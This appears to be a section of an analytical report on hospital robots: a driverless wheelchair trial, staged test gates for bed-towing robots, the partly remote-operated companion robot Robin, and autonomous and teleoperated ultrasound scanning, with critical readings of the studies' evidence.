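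WHILL's chair has also carried patients in a hospital. In *Safety and feasibility of in-hospital autonomous transportation using a driverless mobility*, Takahashi, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) gave 51 patients with painful or weak joints and backs a ride at their hospital in Japan in early 2022. The chair drove 100 metres in a straight line from the orthopaedic reception to the payment counter while ceiling cameras recorded the ride. It hit nobody, but 26 of the patients felt unsafe at some point, 11 of them when the chair passed other patients and four when it stopped suddenly.

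Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the chair was safe, but 51 short rides are not enough to establish that. They excluded people who couldn't walk at all, and the route had no lift, although they thought that using one seemed "technically safe and feasible". Their satisfaction figure of 86% includes patients who gave a score of 3 out of 5, whom they later place in the "dissatisfaction group". Only 63% gave a 4 or 5. The less satisfied patients were in more pain, averaging 53 on a 100-point scale against 35 for the rest, so tests with healthy volunteers would probably overstate patients' satisfaction.

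Guo and Shi mainly criticise developers for usually testing how well a wheelchair navigates in normal conditions. Health facilities also need to know what happens at a locked door, in a crowd with unclear right of way, or when the chair loses its position. Staff at one hospital told them that Moxi had turned on the spot after losing its position, until engineers intervened. Guo and Shi propose measuring how often people intervene, how long recovery takes and how much maintenance the chair needs over several weeks, rather than success on a single run. The chair should also detect signs of trouble, such as repeated turning or a long lack of progress, and report the problem to nearby staff in plain words.

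A passenger can also disagree with the plan. Guo and Shi give the example of a patient on the way to a scan who asks the chair to go back to the ward. They would let staff commands override the patient's during a supervised journey. That is sensible for choosing the destination, but the patient should still be able to stop the chair, particularly if something hurts.

Their own prototype chair, SWee, is meant to accept destinations that were not set in advance. A user can ask for "the vacant chair on the right side of the bed", and a model that links images with language finds it in the camera view. Because this model is slow, it runs only when SWee needs a new target. A separate process combines data from the camera and a laser scanner to track the target and any obstacles 30 times a second. At one metre per second, SWee moves about three centimetres between updates, although it needs further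 distance to brake. All the software runs on a small onboard computer, so SWee, like Moxi 2.0, should not need a network connection to detect people.

SWee addresses a weakness of fixed destinations, which is that a patient left at the door of a room still has to reach the bed. But each new place it can go adds operating conditions that someone has to test. Guo and Shi report no clinical trial and no intervention rate, so their paper supports the list of requirements better than the prototype.

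### Stage gates for one route

The following example and its numbers are hypothetical. A hospital wants a robot to tow beds from one ward to a scanner on the floor below, through two automatic doors and one lift. The hospital keeps the route, hours, bed type and software version constant while it changes the load in four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Gate to pass before going further |
|---|---|---|
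| Empty bed | The robot makes ordinary trips with ward staff on call | 500 trips without hitting anyone, and ward staff resolve every stop within three minutes |
| Weighted dummy | Dummies of different weights carry mock drips, drains and oxygen tubes, and testers trigger sudden stops and power failures, including in the lift | 100 forced stops in which no dummy slides and no tube comes loose, and staff free the bed within 30 seconds each time |
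| Escorted volunteer | A healthy adult rides while a nurse walks within reach of the release | 100 trips without injury, and every volunteer can stop the bed unaided |
| Escorted patient | Alert, stable adults ride with a nurse, starting with those who need no oxygen, drip or monitor | 300 trips without harm, taking no longer than porters take, before sicker patients ride |

The dummy stage covers the most of what empty runs leave untested, because testers can repeat a power failure in a lift without endangering anyone. The hospital should return to this stage if it later changes the braking software or buys heavier beds.

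The last gate, like Eide and Holt's 400-hour gate, is too short to catch any but serious problems. If porters have one incident in 500 trips, as in the Chinese records, a robot with twice that rate would still have about a 30% chance of completing 300 trips without an incident. The section on safety cases covers how much evidence a hospital would need.

Passing all four gates would not justify removing the nurse, because every trip with a person on board would have been escorted. *Developing and psychometrics assessment of a checklist for safe intrahospital patient transfer* lists accompanying staff and monitoring throughout the journey among the components of a safe transfer. The hospital could learn what the escort contributes by recording everything the nurse does on the way, such as asking a visitor to move, untangling a drip line or calming a frightened patient. Better driving software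 might take over asking visitors to move, but not the other two tasks.

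## Robin: a companion robot run partly by remote operators

Robin is a talking robot, about four feet tall, that keeps patients company on children's wards and in dental clinics and nursing homes. It moves on wheels, has no arms and shows a cartoon face on a screen. Its maker, Expper Technologies, which began in Armenia in 2019 and is now based in Glendale, California, gave it the voice and character of a seven-year-old. Moxi's work is mostly getting from place to place, but Robin's job is to talk with patients, so its mistakes reach them directly.

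*How Robin, the robotic companion, keeps patients calm during hospital visits* (Wessling, August 2026) puts the number of sites at around 30. *Expper Technologies Deploys 15 Therapeutic Robots Across Southern California Dental Clinics* (Los Angeles Times), which draws on a 2026 company press release, gives a fleet of more than 40 robots in four states.

### One visit

*Hospitals are leaning on an AI-powered therapy robot* (Golden, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes Robin's rounds at a children's hospital in Orange County, California. A staff member read out a list of patients and how long Robin should spend with each. Robin rolled into the room of a teenager who had been in a car accident and played his favourite song while he danced. In another room, it played a simple version of noughts and crosses.

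Staff choose the patients and can pass on details such as a child's favourite film. The software estimates the child's emotion from their face, adjusts Robin's expression to match, and draws on games, songs and explanations that Expper's team has prepared. An Expper operator watches as Robin moves through the hallways, and operators can step in when the software can't handle a conversation. Davit Martirosyan, Expper's co-founder and head of engineering, told Wessling that Robin stops moving if it loses its connection completely.

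A hospital staff member may also be in the room. When a six-year-old with leukaemia needed a drip at UMass Memorial Children's Medical Center in Massachusetts, a child life specialist came in with Robin. These specialists prepare children for treatment and help them cope with it, often through play. The specialist showed the boy the equipment, and Robin played a cartoon of itself having a drip put in.

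An onlooker often can't tell whether Robin's words come from its software or a remote operator. UMass Memorial Health's *Helping Children Heal, Robin the Robot Enhances Care for Pediatric Patients* describes a conversation with a boy who couldn't speak and answered by choosing pictures on an iPad. Robin's camera picked up the pictures, and when the boy grew frustrated, Robin told him he was doing a great job and needn't rush. Kendra Frederick, who manages the child life team, called this an example of the power of technology. But the reassurance may have come from an operator, since the hospital describes Robin as "human-assisted" and doesn't say who chose what Robin said to the boy.

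Operating Robin is a regular job. Expper Technologies' job advert *Child Interactions Specialist* lists duties such as operating robots in medical settings, facilitating interactions with children and writing daily notes. A similar 2024 advert from Robin the Robot, *Armenian Speaking Interactions Specialist*, offered a permanent full-time post in Yerevan, so some operators may work in a different country from the robot.

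### What does "30% autonomous" mean?

Golden reported in September 2025 that Robin was about 30% autonomous and that remote operators controlled the rest. Eleven months later, Martirosyan told Wessling that "in most situations, AI can handle everything". The software may have improved a great deal in between, but neither Golden nor Martirosyan gave a unit of measurement, and both statements could be true of the same visit, as this invented log shows.

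| Part of the visit | Minutes | Robin's utterances | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the room | 5 | 0 | Operator |
| Greeting and small talk | 2 | 14 | Software |
| Guessing game | 3 | 22 | Software |
| Talk about tomorrow's operation | 4 | 10 | Operator |
| Goodbye | 1 | 4 | Software |
| Drive back | 5 | 0 | Operator |

The software controls six of the visit's 20 minutes (30%) and handles three of the six tasks (50%) and 40 of the 50 utterances (80%). If the maker counted only visits that the software completed without help, this visit would score zero.

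The software's share of control also depends on the setting. In dental clinics Robin usually stands still in the waiting room, because there is little space to move. Without the two drives in this log, the share would double to 60% with no change to the software. Expper's 2026 rollout put 15 robots into one group of dental clinics, which alone could have raised a fleet-wide average.

A single percentage also gives every utterance the same weight. The ten about the operation are the most likely to frighten a child if they go wrong, and better small talk would raise the percentage without making those ten any safer. The percentage doesn't measure how much labour the software saves either, because an operator who watches the whole visit spends 20 minutes on it, however little they do.

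Expper should therefore publish separate figures for driving and conversation, with the unit, the type of site and the software version. Replies that the software drafts and an operator approves should have their own category. As with Moxi, the maker should also count interventions and the minutes people spend on them. For Robin, it should also record whether the software asked for help or the operator noticed the problem. The operator can be on call if the software reliably asks for help, but otherwise someone has to listen all the time.

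### The clinical studies of Robin

The earliest results come from Armenia, where children's joyfulness rose by more than 26% and their stress fell by 34%, according to the Armenian magazine EVN Report. These figures are based on a questionnaire that the children filled in themselves. Public Radio of Armenia describes the study as a two-month pilot with more than 100 children at three clinics, but Fox 11's *Robin the Robot helping to improve lives of children at UCLA hospital* attributes the same percentages to a nine-week study of 200 children. None of the three reports mentions a comparison group, so some of the children may have cheered up because their treatment was over.

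It is also unclear how much of the talking the software did. Mineh Badmagharian, an occupational therapist who observed the study, told EVN Report that the engineers had programmed in a few jokes and riddles. She later led the work on Robin's character, typing its lines from an office and watching how children responded. Robin names the chicken as its favourite animal because that answer made American children laugh.

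The study at UCLA Mattel Children's Hospital in Los Angeles had a comparison group. Between October 2020 and April 2021, child life specialists made hour-long remote visits to children, either through Robin or by video call on a tablet. Children and parents rated the child's positive and negative feelings before and after each visit. UCLA Health's *A visit from a social robot improves hospitalized children’s outlook* gives these changes:

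| Who rated the child | Feelings | After Robin | After the tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Positive | Up 29% | Down 43% |
| Child | Negative | Down 33% | Down 33% |
| Parent | Positive | No change | Up 16% |
| Parent | Negative | Down 75% | No change |

Robin did better on two of the four measures, the tablet did better on one, and they tied on the other. Among parents, 90% said they were extremely likely to ask for another visit from the robot, compared with 60% for the tablet. The study's senior author, surgeon Justin Wagner, told Henderson (2021) in *Improving children’s hospital experiences using a social robot* that the 75% fall was the most statistically compelling result. But children reported the same drop in negative feelings whichever device the specialist used.

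The percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying scores. People usually rate each feeling on this scale from 1 to 5, so an average score can fall by 75% only if it starts at 4 or more, which would mean the children were very distressed. UCLA may have calculated the change in another way. The 43% drop in positive feelings after an hour with a child life specialist on a tablet is also odd, and a small sample could easily produce such a result. Neither the hospital's announcement nor Wagner's interview gives the number of children or indicates whether they were randomly assigned to the robot. The team presented the study at a conference in October 2021, and Karen Khachikyan, Expper's chief executive, said in 2026 that a UCLA study was still on its way to publication.

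In this study, the child life specialists drove Robin, chose its expressions and spoke through it, using a device that made their voices sound like a child's. They found this took practice and time. The team chose not to study Robin's emotion recognition, and Wagner described fully autonomous conversation as something Expper hoped to develop. UCLA Health's earlier launch article, *Welcome, Robin the AI robot*, had credited Robin's "emotional-learning technology" with enabling it to engage realistically with children. A reader of both pages could easily take the study as evidence for that technology, which it did not test.

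### Evidence from other robots

The trial of Huggable, a robotic teddy bear, had a stronger design. Healio's *Teddy bear robot improves mood of hospitalized children* (2019) reports that researchers randomly assigned 54 children aged three to ten to the robot, an on-screen version of the bear, or an ordinary plush bear with a child life specialist. Children with the robot reported a better mood than those with the plush bear. But people ran this robot too, with child life specialists supplying its voice and puppeteers moving it, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *'Huggable,' a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress*.

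*Effectiveness of Social Robots in Relieving Children's and Adolescents' Anxiety, Pain, Fear* (Kauppinen, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on children having surgery or similar treatment. Kauppinen and colleagues found seven studies with 663 children in total, and none used Robin. Only two, both from the same dental faculty in Istanbul, were similar enough to combine. In those trials, 302 children chose one of five faces, from happy to fearful. After treatment, the children with a robot were calmer by 0.51 of a point on average (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.78). Kauppinen and colleagues rated the certainty of this result as moderate.

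That is a modest benefit, and it may be smaller than it looks. The robot group was already calmer by 0.25 of a point before treatment, though this could be chance. In both trials the robot performed during the dental work, so if the children gave their first rating before meeting it, part of the later difference was not due to the robot. The report of the larger trial also doesn't describe how children were assigned to groups.

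The review found little or no effect on pain, fear or stress. One Canadian trial of 103 children, for example, found no difference in pain when staff inserted a drip. None of the studies followed children beyond the day of surgery, and Kauppinen and colleagues warn that novelty and extra attention from researchers may explain some of the benefit. Another study, by Hsu (2026), used automated analysis of children's faces after surgery and found no significant change in how positive their expressions were while they were with a robot.

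Staff also controlled several of the robots in the review, operating one of the Istanbul robots from a keyboard, the other by remote control, and the Canadian robot by tablet. These studies give some reason to think that a robot can distract a child, which is a more limited job than the one Expper wants Robin to do. Because staff controlled these robots, the studies don't show what a robot achieves by holding its own conversation.

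### Why results with an operator don't carry over

At UCLA, both groups of children spent an hour with a trained specialist, so the comparison measured what Robin's body and character added to that person's skill. An autonomous Robin would have the same body but no specialist to notice that a joke hasn't worked or that a question about anaesthesia is really about dying. The software might still help children, and it could visit more of them. It might even do better with a child who is tired of adults. But no child in the study talked to the software, so the study didn't test any of these possibilities.

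The safety record doesn't carry over either. A specialist who speaks through Robin rejects bad replies before the child hears them, so a study without incidents shows that the specialist was careful but doesn't test the software alone. Expper could first test the software in *shadow mode*, in which it composes replies that nobody hears while a person does the talking. Clinicians could then compare the two sets of replies. This would catch many bad replies safely, but each software reply would follow something the specialist said, so reviewers would never see how a conversation develops after several software replies in a row.

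After that, the software would have to talk to children while someone listened who could cut in. This stage would need many visits, because even if the software completed 25 without a harmful reply, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as about one visit in nine, at the 95% confidence level.

A trial of the effect could use the same robot for both groups and randomly assign whether a specialist or the software speaks. Some robots can already switch between the two. The humanoid Alter-Ego, for example, can speak through a language model or carry its operator's voice. *Preliminary usability evaluation of a teleoperated humanoid robot for pediatric waiting-room observation* (Scrocco, Bordini and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Alter-Ego with 13 professionals and no patients. With about 64 children in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference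 of half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call moderate. The children and the people rating them would not need to know whether a specialist or the software was speaking on a given day, as long as families knew beforehand that it could be either. This would be an advantage over the trials that Kauppinen and colleagues reviewed, where every child could see whether there was a robot.

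### Telling families that a person may be speaking

Ordinary visits require the same honesty. Expper talks openly to journalists about its operators but doesn't appear to have published what it tells families. The leukaemia patient's mother told Golden that meeting Robin again was special "because she remembered him". That memory may have come from the software, an operator or someone's notes, and the mother might have felt differently about each.

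Hiding the operator matters more when children share secrets. Thomas Guggina, a children's doctor at UMass Memorial, said patients tell Robin things they feel too insecure to tell their family or the care team. Many patients on that ward arrive after a mental health crisis or a suicide attempt. A teenager who thinks only a machine is listening may be confiding in an adult in another city. That adult might get help faster than software would, which is a good reason to have an operator but doesn't justify hiding the operator from patients.

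Disclosure may only slightly spoil the character, since children enjoy puppets while knowing that someone moves them. A hospital could test this. Parents could receive a full explanation, and a young child could hear that a grown-up sometimes helps Robin talk. A light on the robot could show when an operator is connected. In *Can social robots improve the hospital experience of children?*, Buele, Junta-Andagana and colleagues (2026) call for clear consent from families and assent (the child's own agreement). Consent and assent mean little if the family doesn't know who is taking part in the conversation.

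### What operators see and hear

Robin carries a camera and microphone into rooms where children are undressed, upset or talking to doctors. Frederick said that "nothing is recorded" during visits at UMass Memorial, and that the hospital's IT and compliance staff had checked the robot. Khachikyan told Golden that Expper collects more data with each interaction, in compliance with the US health privacy law HIPAA, and that the data brings Robin closer to working independently.

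These statements don't necessarily conflict. UMass Memorial may have its own arrangement, its practice may have changed since Frederick spoke, or Expper may keep operators' notes and usage figures but no video. Families can't tell which explanation is right from what the company and the hospital have published. A promise not to record also doesn't cover what an operator sees live.

Before accepting the robot, a hospital should find out who can connect to it and from which country, what they write down, how long Expper keeps those notes, and whether it uses them to train the software. A parent or nurse should also be able to switch off the camera when a doctor comes in. These terms become more important as Expper relies more on data from patients' visits to reduce its need for operators.

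### Attachment

Expper's founders have not settled on what Robin is to a patient. Khachikyan, who had a lonely childhood, set out to build a robot that could be a person's friend. Martirosyan now says that robots "definitely cannot be their friends" and must be something between a person and a gadget. In the same interview, however, he described the backstory that children will hear, in which Robin is a visitor from space who wants to become friends with everyone.

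Some attachment to Robin is useful. A child who had trouble walking after a car accident got out of bed and used a walker to reach the playroom because Robin was there. Attachment becomes a risk when Robin leaves or the hospital ends its contract. The studies of children having surgery ended on the day of the operation, so they provide no evidence about this risk. UMass Memorial makes Robin available only from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., which protects sleep, meals and time with family. Staff explain the limited hours by saying that Robin has to rest and recharge.

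The pretence goes further when Robin tells a child that it has had the same procedure. A seven-year-old may take this as play, like putting a bandage on a doll. Golden compares Robin's role in nursing homes to that of a grandchild, but some residents with dementia may believe that Robin really is one. Staff who know the resident should decide whether comfort based on that belief is acceptable, and relatives should know about it.

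### Wrong and harmful replies

Expper tries to reduce the risk of Robin saying something wrong in several ways. Its content team, which EVN Report put at about 30 psychologists, researches new films and games before adding them to Robin's topics. Robin stays kind even when a child is rude. When a child raises something unfamiliar, Robin apologises for not knowing about it and asks the child to explain. The operators and hospital staff are further safeguards.

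Asking for an explanation works well when a child mentions a new video game, because children enjoy being the teacher. It could be a poor response to a child who mentions wanting to die or being hit at home, because Robin should be fetching an adult, not inviting the child to say more. Software that doesn't recognise such a remark can't call the operator either, so this safeguard is most likely to miss the hardest cases. Before operators stop listening to every visit, Expper should show how often the software misses such remarks, including hints and jokes.

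Some replies are harmful only to particular patients. At UMass Memorial, Robin helped a child who was afraid to eat and drink after surgery. It paused a game every few minutes so they could take a sip together, and after about 45 minutes the child had drunk enough to go home. The same prompt would be dangerous for a child who must fast before an anaesthetic, and a filter for offensive language would not catch it because the wording is friendly. To prevent this mistake, either the robot needs to know which child it is with and what that child may do that day, or staff must approve the activity each time.

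A lost connection raises a similar problem. Stopping is a sensible safe state for Robin's wheels, but Martirosyan did not say what happens to the conversation. If Robin falls silent while a child is describing self-harm, the child may think they said something wrong. It would be better for Robin to say a short prepared sentence and alert the nurses' station, which it would have to do without the operator.

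A hospital can also avoid these hazards by choosing a robot that doesn't talk. *Impact of a Social Robot on Hospitalized Children* (2026) describes a Japanese hospital that put two LOVOTs, soft and warm companion robots that communicate without words, in its children's playroom. Being wordless keeps them from giving bad advice about a scan, though it also means they can't explain one.

### From company to physical care

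Khachikyan wants Robin to take on more care work. He told Golden that the next step is for Robin to measure patients' vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, and send them to the medical team. In homes for older people, the company says, Robin already monitors residents for fall risks. In the longer term, Khachikyan wants Robin to help older patients change their clothes and use the toilet. Such functions can change a robot's legal status.

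Vital-sign measurements are easier to test than companionship, because a nurse can measure the same patient at the same time and compare the results. But errors have more serious consequences. If Robin reports a normal pulse for a deteriorating patient, and the ward has cut back checks because Robin does them, staff may not notice for hours. Robin's popularity with patients is not evidence that its readings are accurate, and it might make staff trust them too readily.

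Robin has no arms, so helping patients dress or use the toilet would require a different machine. That machine would have to support an unsteady person's weight, and it couldn't simply stop if the person were halfway to standing. Years of pleasant conversations would provide almost no evidence that a robot could do this safely, though they might show that patients will let it into the room. Eide and Holt's permit scheme would allow such help only under live supervision. If Expper kept its present arrangement, a remote operator would supervise through a camera in the bathroom, and many patients might reasonably prefer to wait for a nurse.

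## Ultrasound robots: from a remote sonographer to automatic scanning

An ultrasound scanner sends sound waves into the body through a handheld probe and builds a picture from the echoes. A robot that holds the probe has to press it against the patient, and neither Moxi nor Robin is meant to press on patients. Developers have built ultrasound robots for teleoperation, shared control and supervised autonomy, so ultrasound shows how one task changes as a robot takes over more of it.

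### What a sonographer controls

A sonographer, the person who performs the scan, controls the probe's position, angle and pressure while watching the image. Position matters because ultrasound can't get through bone or air, so the sonographer has to view the liver from below or between the ribs. Angle matters because a slanted cut through a round blood vessel makes it look oval. Pressure keeps the probe in contact with the skin, and gel fills the remaining gaps. Qin, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions*, add that the sonographer's other hand adjusts the scanner's settings throughout. Learning all this typically takes several years, according to *UltraHiT* (2025).

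The right pressure varies widely between patients. In *A Robotic Ultrasound System for Automated Abdominal Aorta Screening*, Zheng, Geale and colleagues (2026) measured the force clinicians applied while scanning the aorta, the main artery through the abdomen, in ten volunteers. Peak force ranged from 5 to 55 newtons and averaged about 23. Ten newtons is roughly the weight of a litre of water.

### A radiologist in another room

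In *Validation of a tele-robotic ultrasound system for abdomen and thyroid gland explorations* (2025), Antolin, Roson and colleagues tested a teleoperated robot at a hospital in Barcelona. The radiologist held a mock probe against a panel. The console measured how the mock probe turned and slid and how hard the radiologist pushed it, and a robotic arm in another room copied these movements with a real probe. The ultrasound image, camera views and sound came back over a 5G network with a delay under 200 milliseconds. A coloured bar showed how hard the real probe was pressing, which the radiologist couldn't judge from the feel of the panel. Staff could set the arm's force range anywhere between 3 and 40 newtons.

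The 64 participants were healthy volunteers and outpatients without serious illness. One radiologist scanned them remotely, and a second, who didn't know the results, then scanned them by hand. The remote abdominal scans showed 22 of the 25 incidental findings, and the three they missed were simple cysts. In the thyroid, the remote radiologist missed one low-risk nodule and graded another too low because its calcium deposits didn't show up.

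The radiologist needed about 20 abdominal scans to learn the system. Even after that, robotic scans showed the left kidney in cross-section in 74% of people, compared with 97% for scans by hand. The robot's arm moves less freely than a hand, and the robot had no camera on the patient's left side.

These are good results for routine scans of slim, cooperative people, but the robot relied on an assistant, who applied the gel, moved the arm or camera when necessary, helped patients turn over and could press the emergency stop. Antolin and colleagues did not report how often the assistant had to solve a problem. The assistants had no previous ultrasound training, so a remote clinic could use such a robot without a sonographer on site, but it would still need someone beside the patient.

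Both rooms were also in the same department, which made this an easy test of remote scanning. Antolin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Adams and colleagues in a remote area, where 28% of 87 examinations were inadequate for diagnosis. That study used an older robot, MELODY, which relies on the assistant to press and slide the probe. *Teleultrasound in obstetrics*, a review of remote scans in pregnancy, found that transmission delays were a common obstacle and that inexperienced helpers often had to reposition the probe. Remote measurements of the fetus agreed closely with conventional ones, but the examinations were not always complete. In one study, the robot showed an important brain structure in only a third of cases, while conventional scans showed it in all of them.

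### The robot presses and the person steers

Delay makes it particularly hard to control the probe's pressure. If a patient coughs, the abdomen pushes up against the probe, and a remote radiologist sees the force rise only after the delay and then needs time to react. With shared control, an automatic controller beside the patient regulates the pressure while the radiologist steers the probe.

The person first sets a target force and an upper limit. A sensor in the probe holder measures the actual force, and the software moves the probe in or out along its own axis to correct any difference. Meanwhile, the person slides and tilts the probe to find the view. The software combines the two sets of movements and repeats the correction many times a second. Engineers call this hybrid position–force control. In its simplest form, each correction is proportional to the error:

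Δx = k(F_d − F)

Here F_d is the desired force, F is the measured force, and Δx is how far the probe moves towards the body, or away from it if negative. The constant k, called the gain, sets how strongly the robot reacts. For example, the target might be 10 newtons and the gain 0.5 millimetres per newton, with the patient's abdomen pushing back with one more newton for each millimetre the probe advances. If the sensor measures 8 newtons, the error is 2 newtons and the probe moves in by 1 millimetre, which raises the force to 9. The next correction is half a millimetre and raises the force to 9.5, so the error halves each time.

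The same gain can make the force unstable over a rib. If the stiffness there is 5 newtons per millimetre, the first correction raises the force from 8 newtons to 13. The robot then backs out by 1.5 millimetres and the force falls to 5.5 newtons, so it moves in by 2.25 millimetres and the force rises to almost 17. Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − kK, where K is the body's stiffness, so the force settles only if kK is less than 2. A lower gain would be stable over the rib but slower on the abdomen. Qin and colleagues describe controllers that avoid this compromise by estimating how the tissue responds during the scan.

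The measurements from Zheng and colleagues' robot are consistent with this. The force was within the target band for 72% of readings on average and more than 2 newtons outside it for only 2.7%. The force was steadier in heavier volunteers, possibly because their abdomens are softer, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that with ten people this could be chance.

Qin and colleagues distinguish three thresholds for contact force: the minimum for a usable image, the maximum for safety, and the point at which the patient becomes uncomfortable, which may be well below the safety limit. Comfort also depends on the part of the body, so a limit that suits the abdomen may be too high for the neck. In Barcelona, 20 of the 37 people who had a thyroid scan agreed that the robot pressed harder than a person would, compared with 8 of the 51 who had an abdominal scan.

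A low force limit can also make the robot less useful for some patients. Zheng and colleagues capped their robot at 15 newtons and aimed for 8 to 12, because pressing harder improved the image little in most volunteers. Clinicians had used more than 40 newtons in several of the manual scans. Under the cap, the robot still produced usable images of the heaviest volunteer, who had a body mass index of 33, but their quality was lower than in slimmer people. One person is too few to show that the cap would work for obese patients in general, so a hospital might at first exclude them from robotic scans.

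The software can also share control with the operator. Qin and colleagues describe a system that automatically kept the carotid artery, which runs up the neck, centred in the image during a remote scan, so the operator didn't have to correct for every small movement of the patient.

### How a robot scans by itself

Zheng and colleagues built their robot at King's College London to screen for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the aorta that is often fatal if it bursts. Before the scan, a depth camera captures the shape of the abdomen, and software turns it into a three-dimensional surface. Markers on the patient and the robot let the software align the two. In earlier tests, this method misplaced the probe by an average of about 5.5 millimetres sideways and 8.2 millimetres in depth. The force controller compensates for the depth error by adjusting the probe until the contact force is right.

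The operator then draws a rectangle on the image of the abdomen and confirms the target force. The software plans a path across that area, keeping the probe at right angles to the skin, and the robot follows the path while the force controller runs. If the patient moves, the camera tracks the markers.

This robot's software analyses the ultrasound images only after the sweep, so the robot can't use them to steer, go back for a better view or stop early. If a sweep is poor, the operator has to repeat it. Zheng and colleagues rate the robot at Level 3 on a scale made for ultrasound robots. On Yang and colleagues' scale it would be closer to Level 2, because the operator chooses the area and the robot carries out the sweep.

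Other robots adjust the probe as they scan. Some keep the target centred in the image, and others tilt the probe when poor contact darkens part of the image. *Visuotactile and Explicitly Force-Controlled Robotic Ultrasound for Abdominal Volumetric Reconstruction* (2026) describes a robot that locates the edge of the rib cage by touch, then changes the path planned from the camera so that the probe scans underneath the ribs, as an expert would. UltraHiT learned from recorded scans of 28 people how to search for the internal carotid artery, and located it in 95% of attempts on people outside that group.

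The robot also has to decide when a view is good enough. Zheng and colleagues' software scores each picture by a formula:

Q = 0.4S + 0.35D + 0.25E

S measures sharpness, D the spread of grey levels and E the density of edges, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives clear pictures high scores, but those pictures don't always show the aorta. In the heaviest volunteer, some of the highest scores went to pictures taken before the probe had reached the aorta, so a robot that stopped at the first high score could finish with a sharp image of the wrong place.

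In *From Freehand Demonstrations to Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound* (2026), the software can learn to make this decision from examples of complete scans rather than from a formula for sharpness. The developers recorded 294 handheld scans of the liver, gallbladder, kidney and an artery in the arm, and someone marked the earliest moment at which each scan could stop. All the volunteers were healthy, however, and a view that is enough for a normal liver may not be enough for one with a tumour at its edge.

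### What the trials of automatic scanning measured

Zheng and colleagues tested their robot on the same ten healthy volunteers, nine of them aged between 20 and 30. An operator supervised every session and could take manual control, while a clinician watched the images. Each volunteer also held a button that would have cut the power, but nobody pressed it. Two clinicians judged that the robot had produced usable images of the aorta in all ten people.

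That result allowed for repeated sweeps. If the aorta wasn't clear, the operator changed the settings and repeated the sweep until it was, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how many repeats this took. They mention a few other interruptions, such as moving a volunteer because the chosen area was beyond the robot's reach. The final sweep took between 30 seconds and a minute, about as long as a clinician needs for a slim person. The whole session took 15 to 30 minutes, including an experiment to find the best force.

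The trial also provides little evidence about diagnosis. The software's measurements of the aorta differed from the clinicians' by 1.45 millimetres on average, but the images for this comparison appear to come from the clinicians' own scans, so it tests the measuring software and not the robot's scanning. None of the volunteers had an aneurysm, which doctors usually diagnose when the aorta reaches 30 millimetres, and the widest aorta measured 17.9. In one volunteer, the software's measurement was 4.6 millimetres too small, an error that would make a 34-millimetre aneurysm look normal.

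*Feasibility and preliminary validation of an autonomous robotic ultrasound system* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing diagnosis. Each of the 21 participants had one thyroid scan by the robot and one by a human operator, in random order. The robot completed 20 of its 21 scans without human intervention. It detected nodules in eight of the nine people in whom the human operator found them.

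With only nine such people, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 52% to nearly 100%. The robot fully covered the narrow bridge between the two halves of the thyroid in 80% of participants, so in the others it could miss a nodule there even if its software recognised nodules perfectly. The detection rate also doesn't measure how well the robot correctly identifies people without nodules, which screening requires.

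### Good images and correct diagnoses

A trial of ARTHUR, a robot that scans hands for arthritis, shows how much a system's performance can differ between capturing images and making a diagnosis. The robot has the CE mark, so its maker can sell it in Europe. Its camera finds the joints, its arm places the probe on each one, and separate software called DIANA scores the images for inflammation. *Diagnostic performance and reliability of robotic ultrasonography and artificial intelligence-driven synovitis assessment* (Ammitzbøll-Danielsen, Østergaard and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which tested the robot in Copenhagen on 29 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 20 healthy people. A nurse positioned the hands and checked the gel during every scan.

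The robot captured about 98% of the joints, and nobody was harmed. But it distinguished patients from healthy people with only 59% accuracy, compared with 98% for a rheumatologist using an ultrasound probe. The robot's first scan correctly identified one of the 20 healthy people as healthy, and its second identified none. Classifying every participant as a patient would also have been 59% accurate, because 29 of the 49 were patients.

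The reported sensitivity of 60% (the share of patients correctly identified) doesn't fit these results. If the robot was right about 29 people and only one of them was healthy, it must have identified 28 of the 29 patients. The 60% matches the share of positive results that were correct, which is 28 out of 47. ARTHUR's problem was false alarms, which in practice could send healthy people for unnecessary appointments or treatment.

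The rheumatologist's 98% is probably too high, since the rheumatologist knew who had arthritis. Even so, the robot's inflammation scores separated the two groups poorly. On a scale from 0 to 66, the rheumatologist's median score was 10 for patients and 3 for healthy people, while the robot's was 18 for patients and 16.5 for healthy people. Ammitzbøll-Danielsen and colleagues suspect that the images were slightly too dark for the scoring software, although most looked normal to a person.

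The robot was also not very consistent. When Ammitzbøll-Danielsen and colleagues had it scan each patient twice in a row, the two total scores were within one point of each other in only 11 of the 29 patients. Qin and colleagues' claim that robots already produce more standardised images than physicians do may be true of some robots, but holding a probe steadily doesn't help much if small changes in the image alter the result.

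Qin and colleagues distinguish a robot that can scan safely from one whose results doctors can rely on. A hospital that wants to test both should measure three things separately: how often the robot gets complete, usable images at the first attempt, how accurately a specialist reads those images, and how accurately the software does. If the specialist does well and the software doesn't, the hospital could use the robot to scan and leave the diagnosis to a person. Ammitzbøll-Danielsen and colleagues suggest testing this with ARTHUR, but nobody has yet done so.

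The test must also include enough people with the disease. If one in 100 people invited for screening had an aneurysm, a trial of 1,000 people would include only about ten aneurysms. Even if the robot found all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in four, at the 95% confidence level. Developers would do better to add patients with known aneurysms, as Zheng and colleagues plan to do, and not tell the people who read the scans which patients these are.

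### What people still do

The division of work below follows the stages of a scan that Qin and colleagues describe. Individual robots differ, especially in the last column.

| Part of the scan | Teleoperation | Shared control | Supervised autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply gel and position the patient | Assistant | Assistant or sonographer | Assistant or sonographer |
| Choose where to start | Remote sonographer | Sonographer | Often a person, sometimes software |
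| Control the pressure | Remote sonographer, within the robot's limits | Robot | Robot |
| Slide and tilt the probe | Remote sonographer | Sonographer, sometimes with help from software | Robot |
| Decide that the view is good enough | Remote sonographer | Sonographer | Software or a supervising person |

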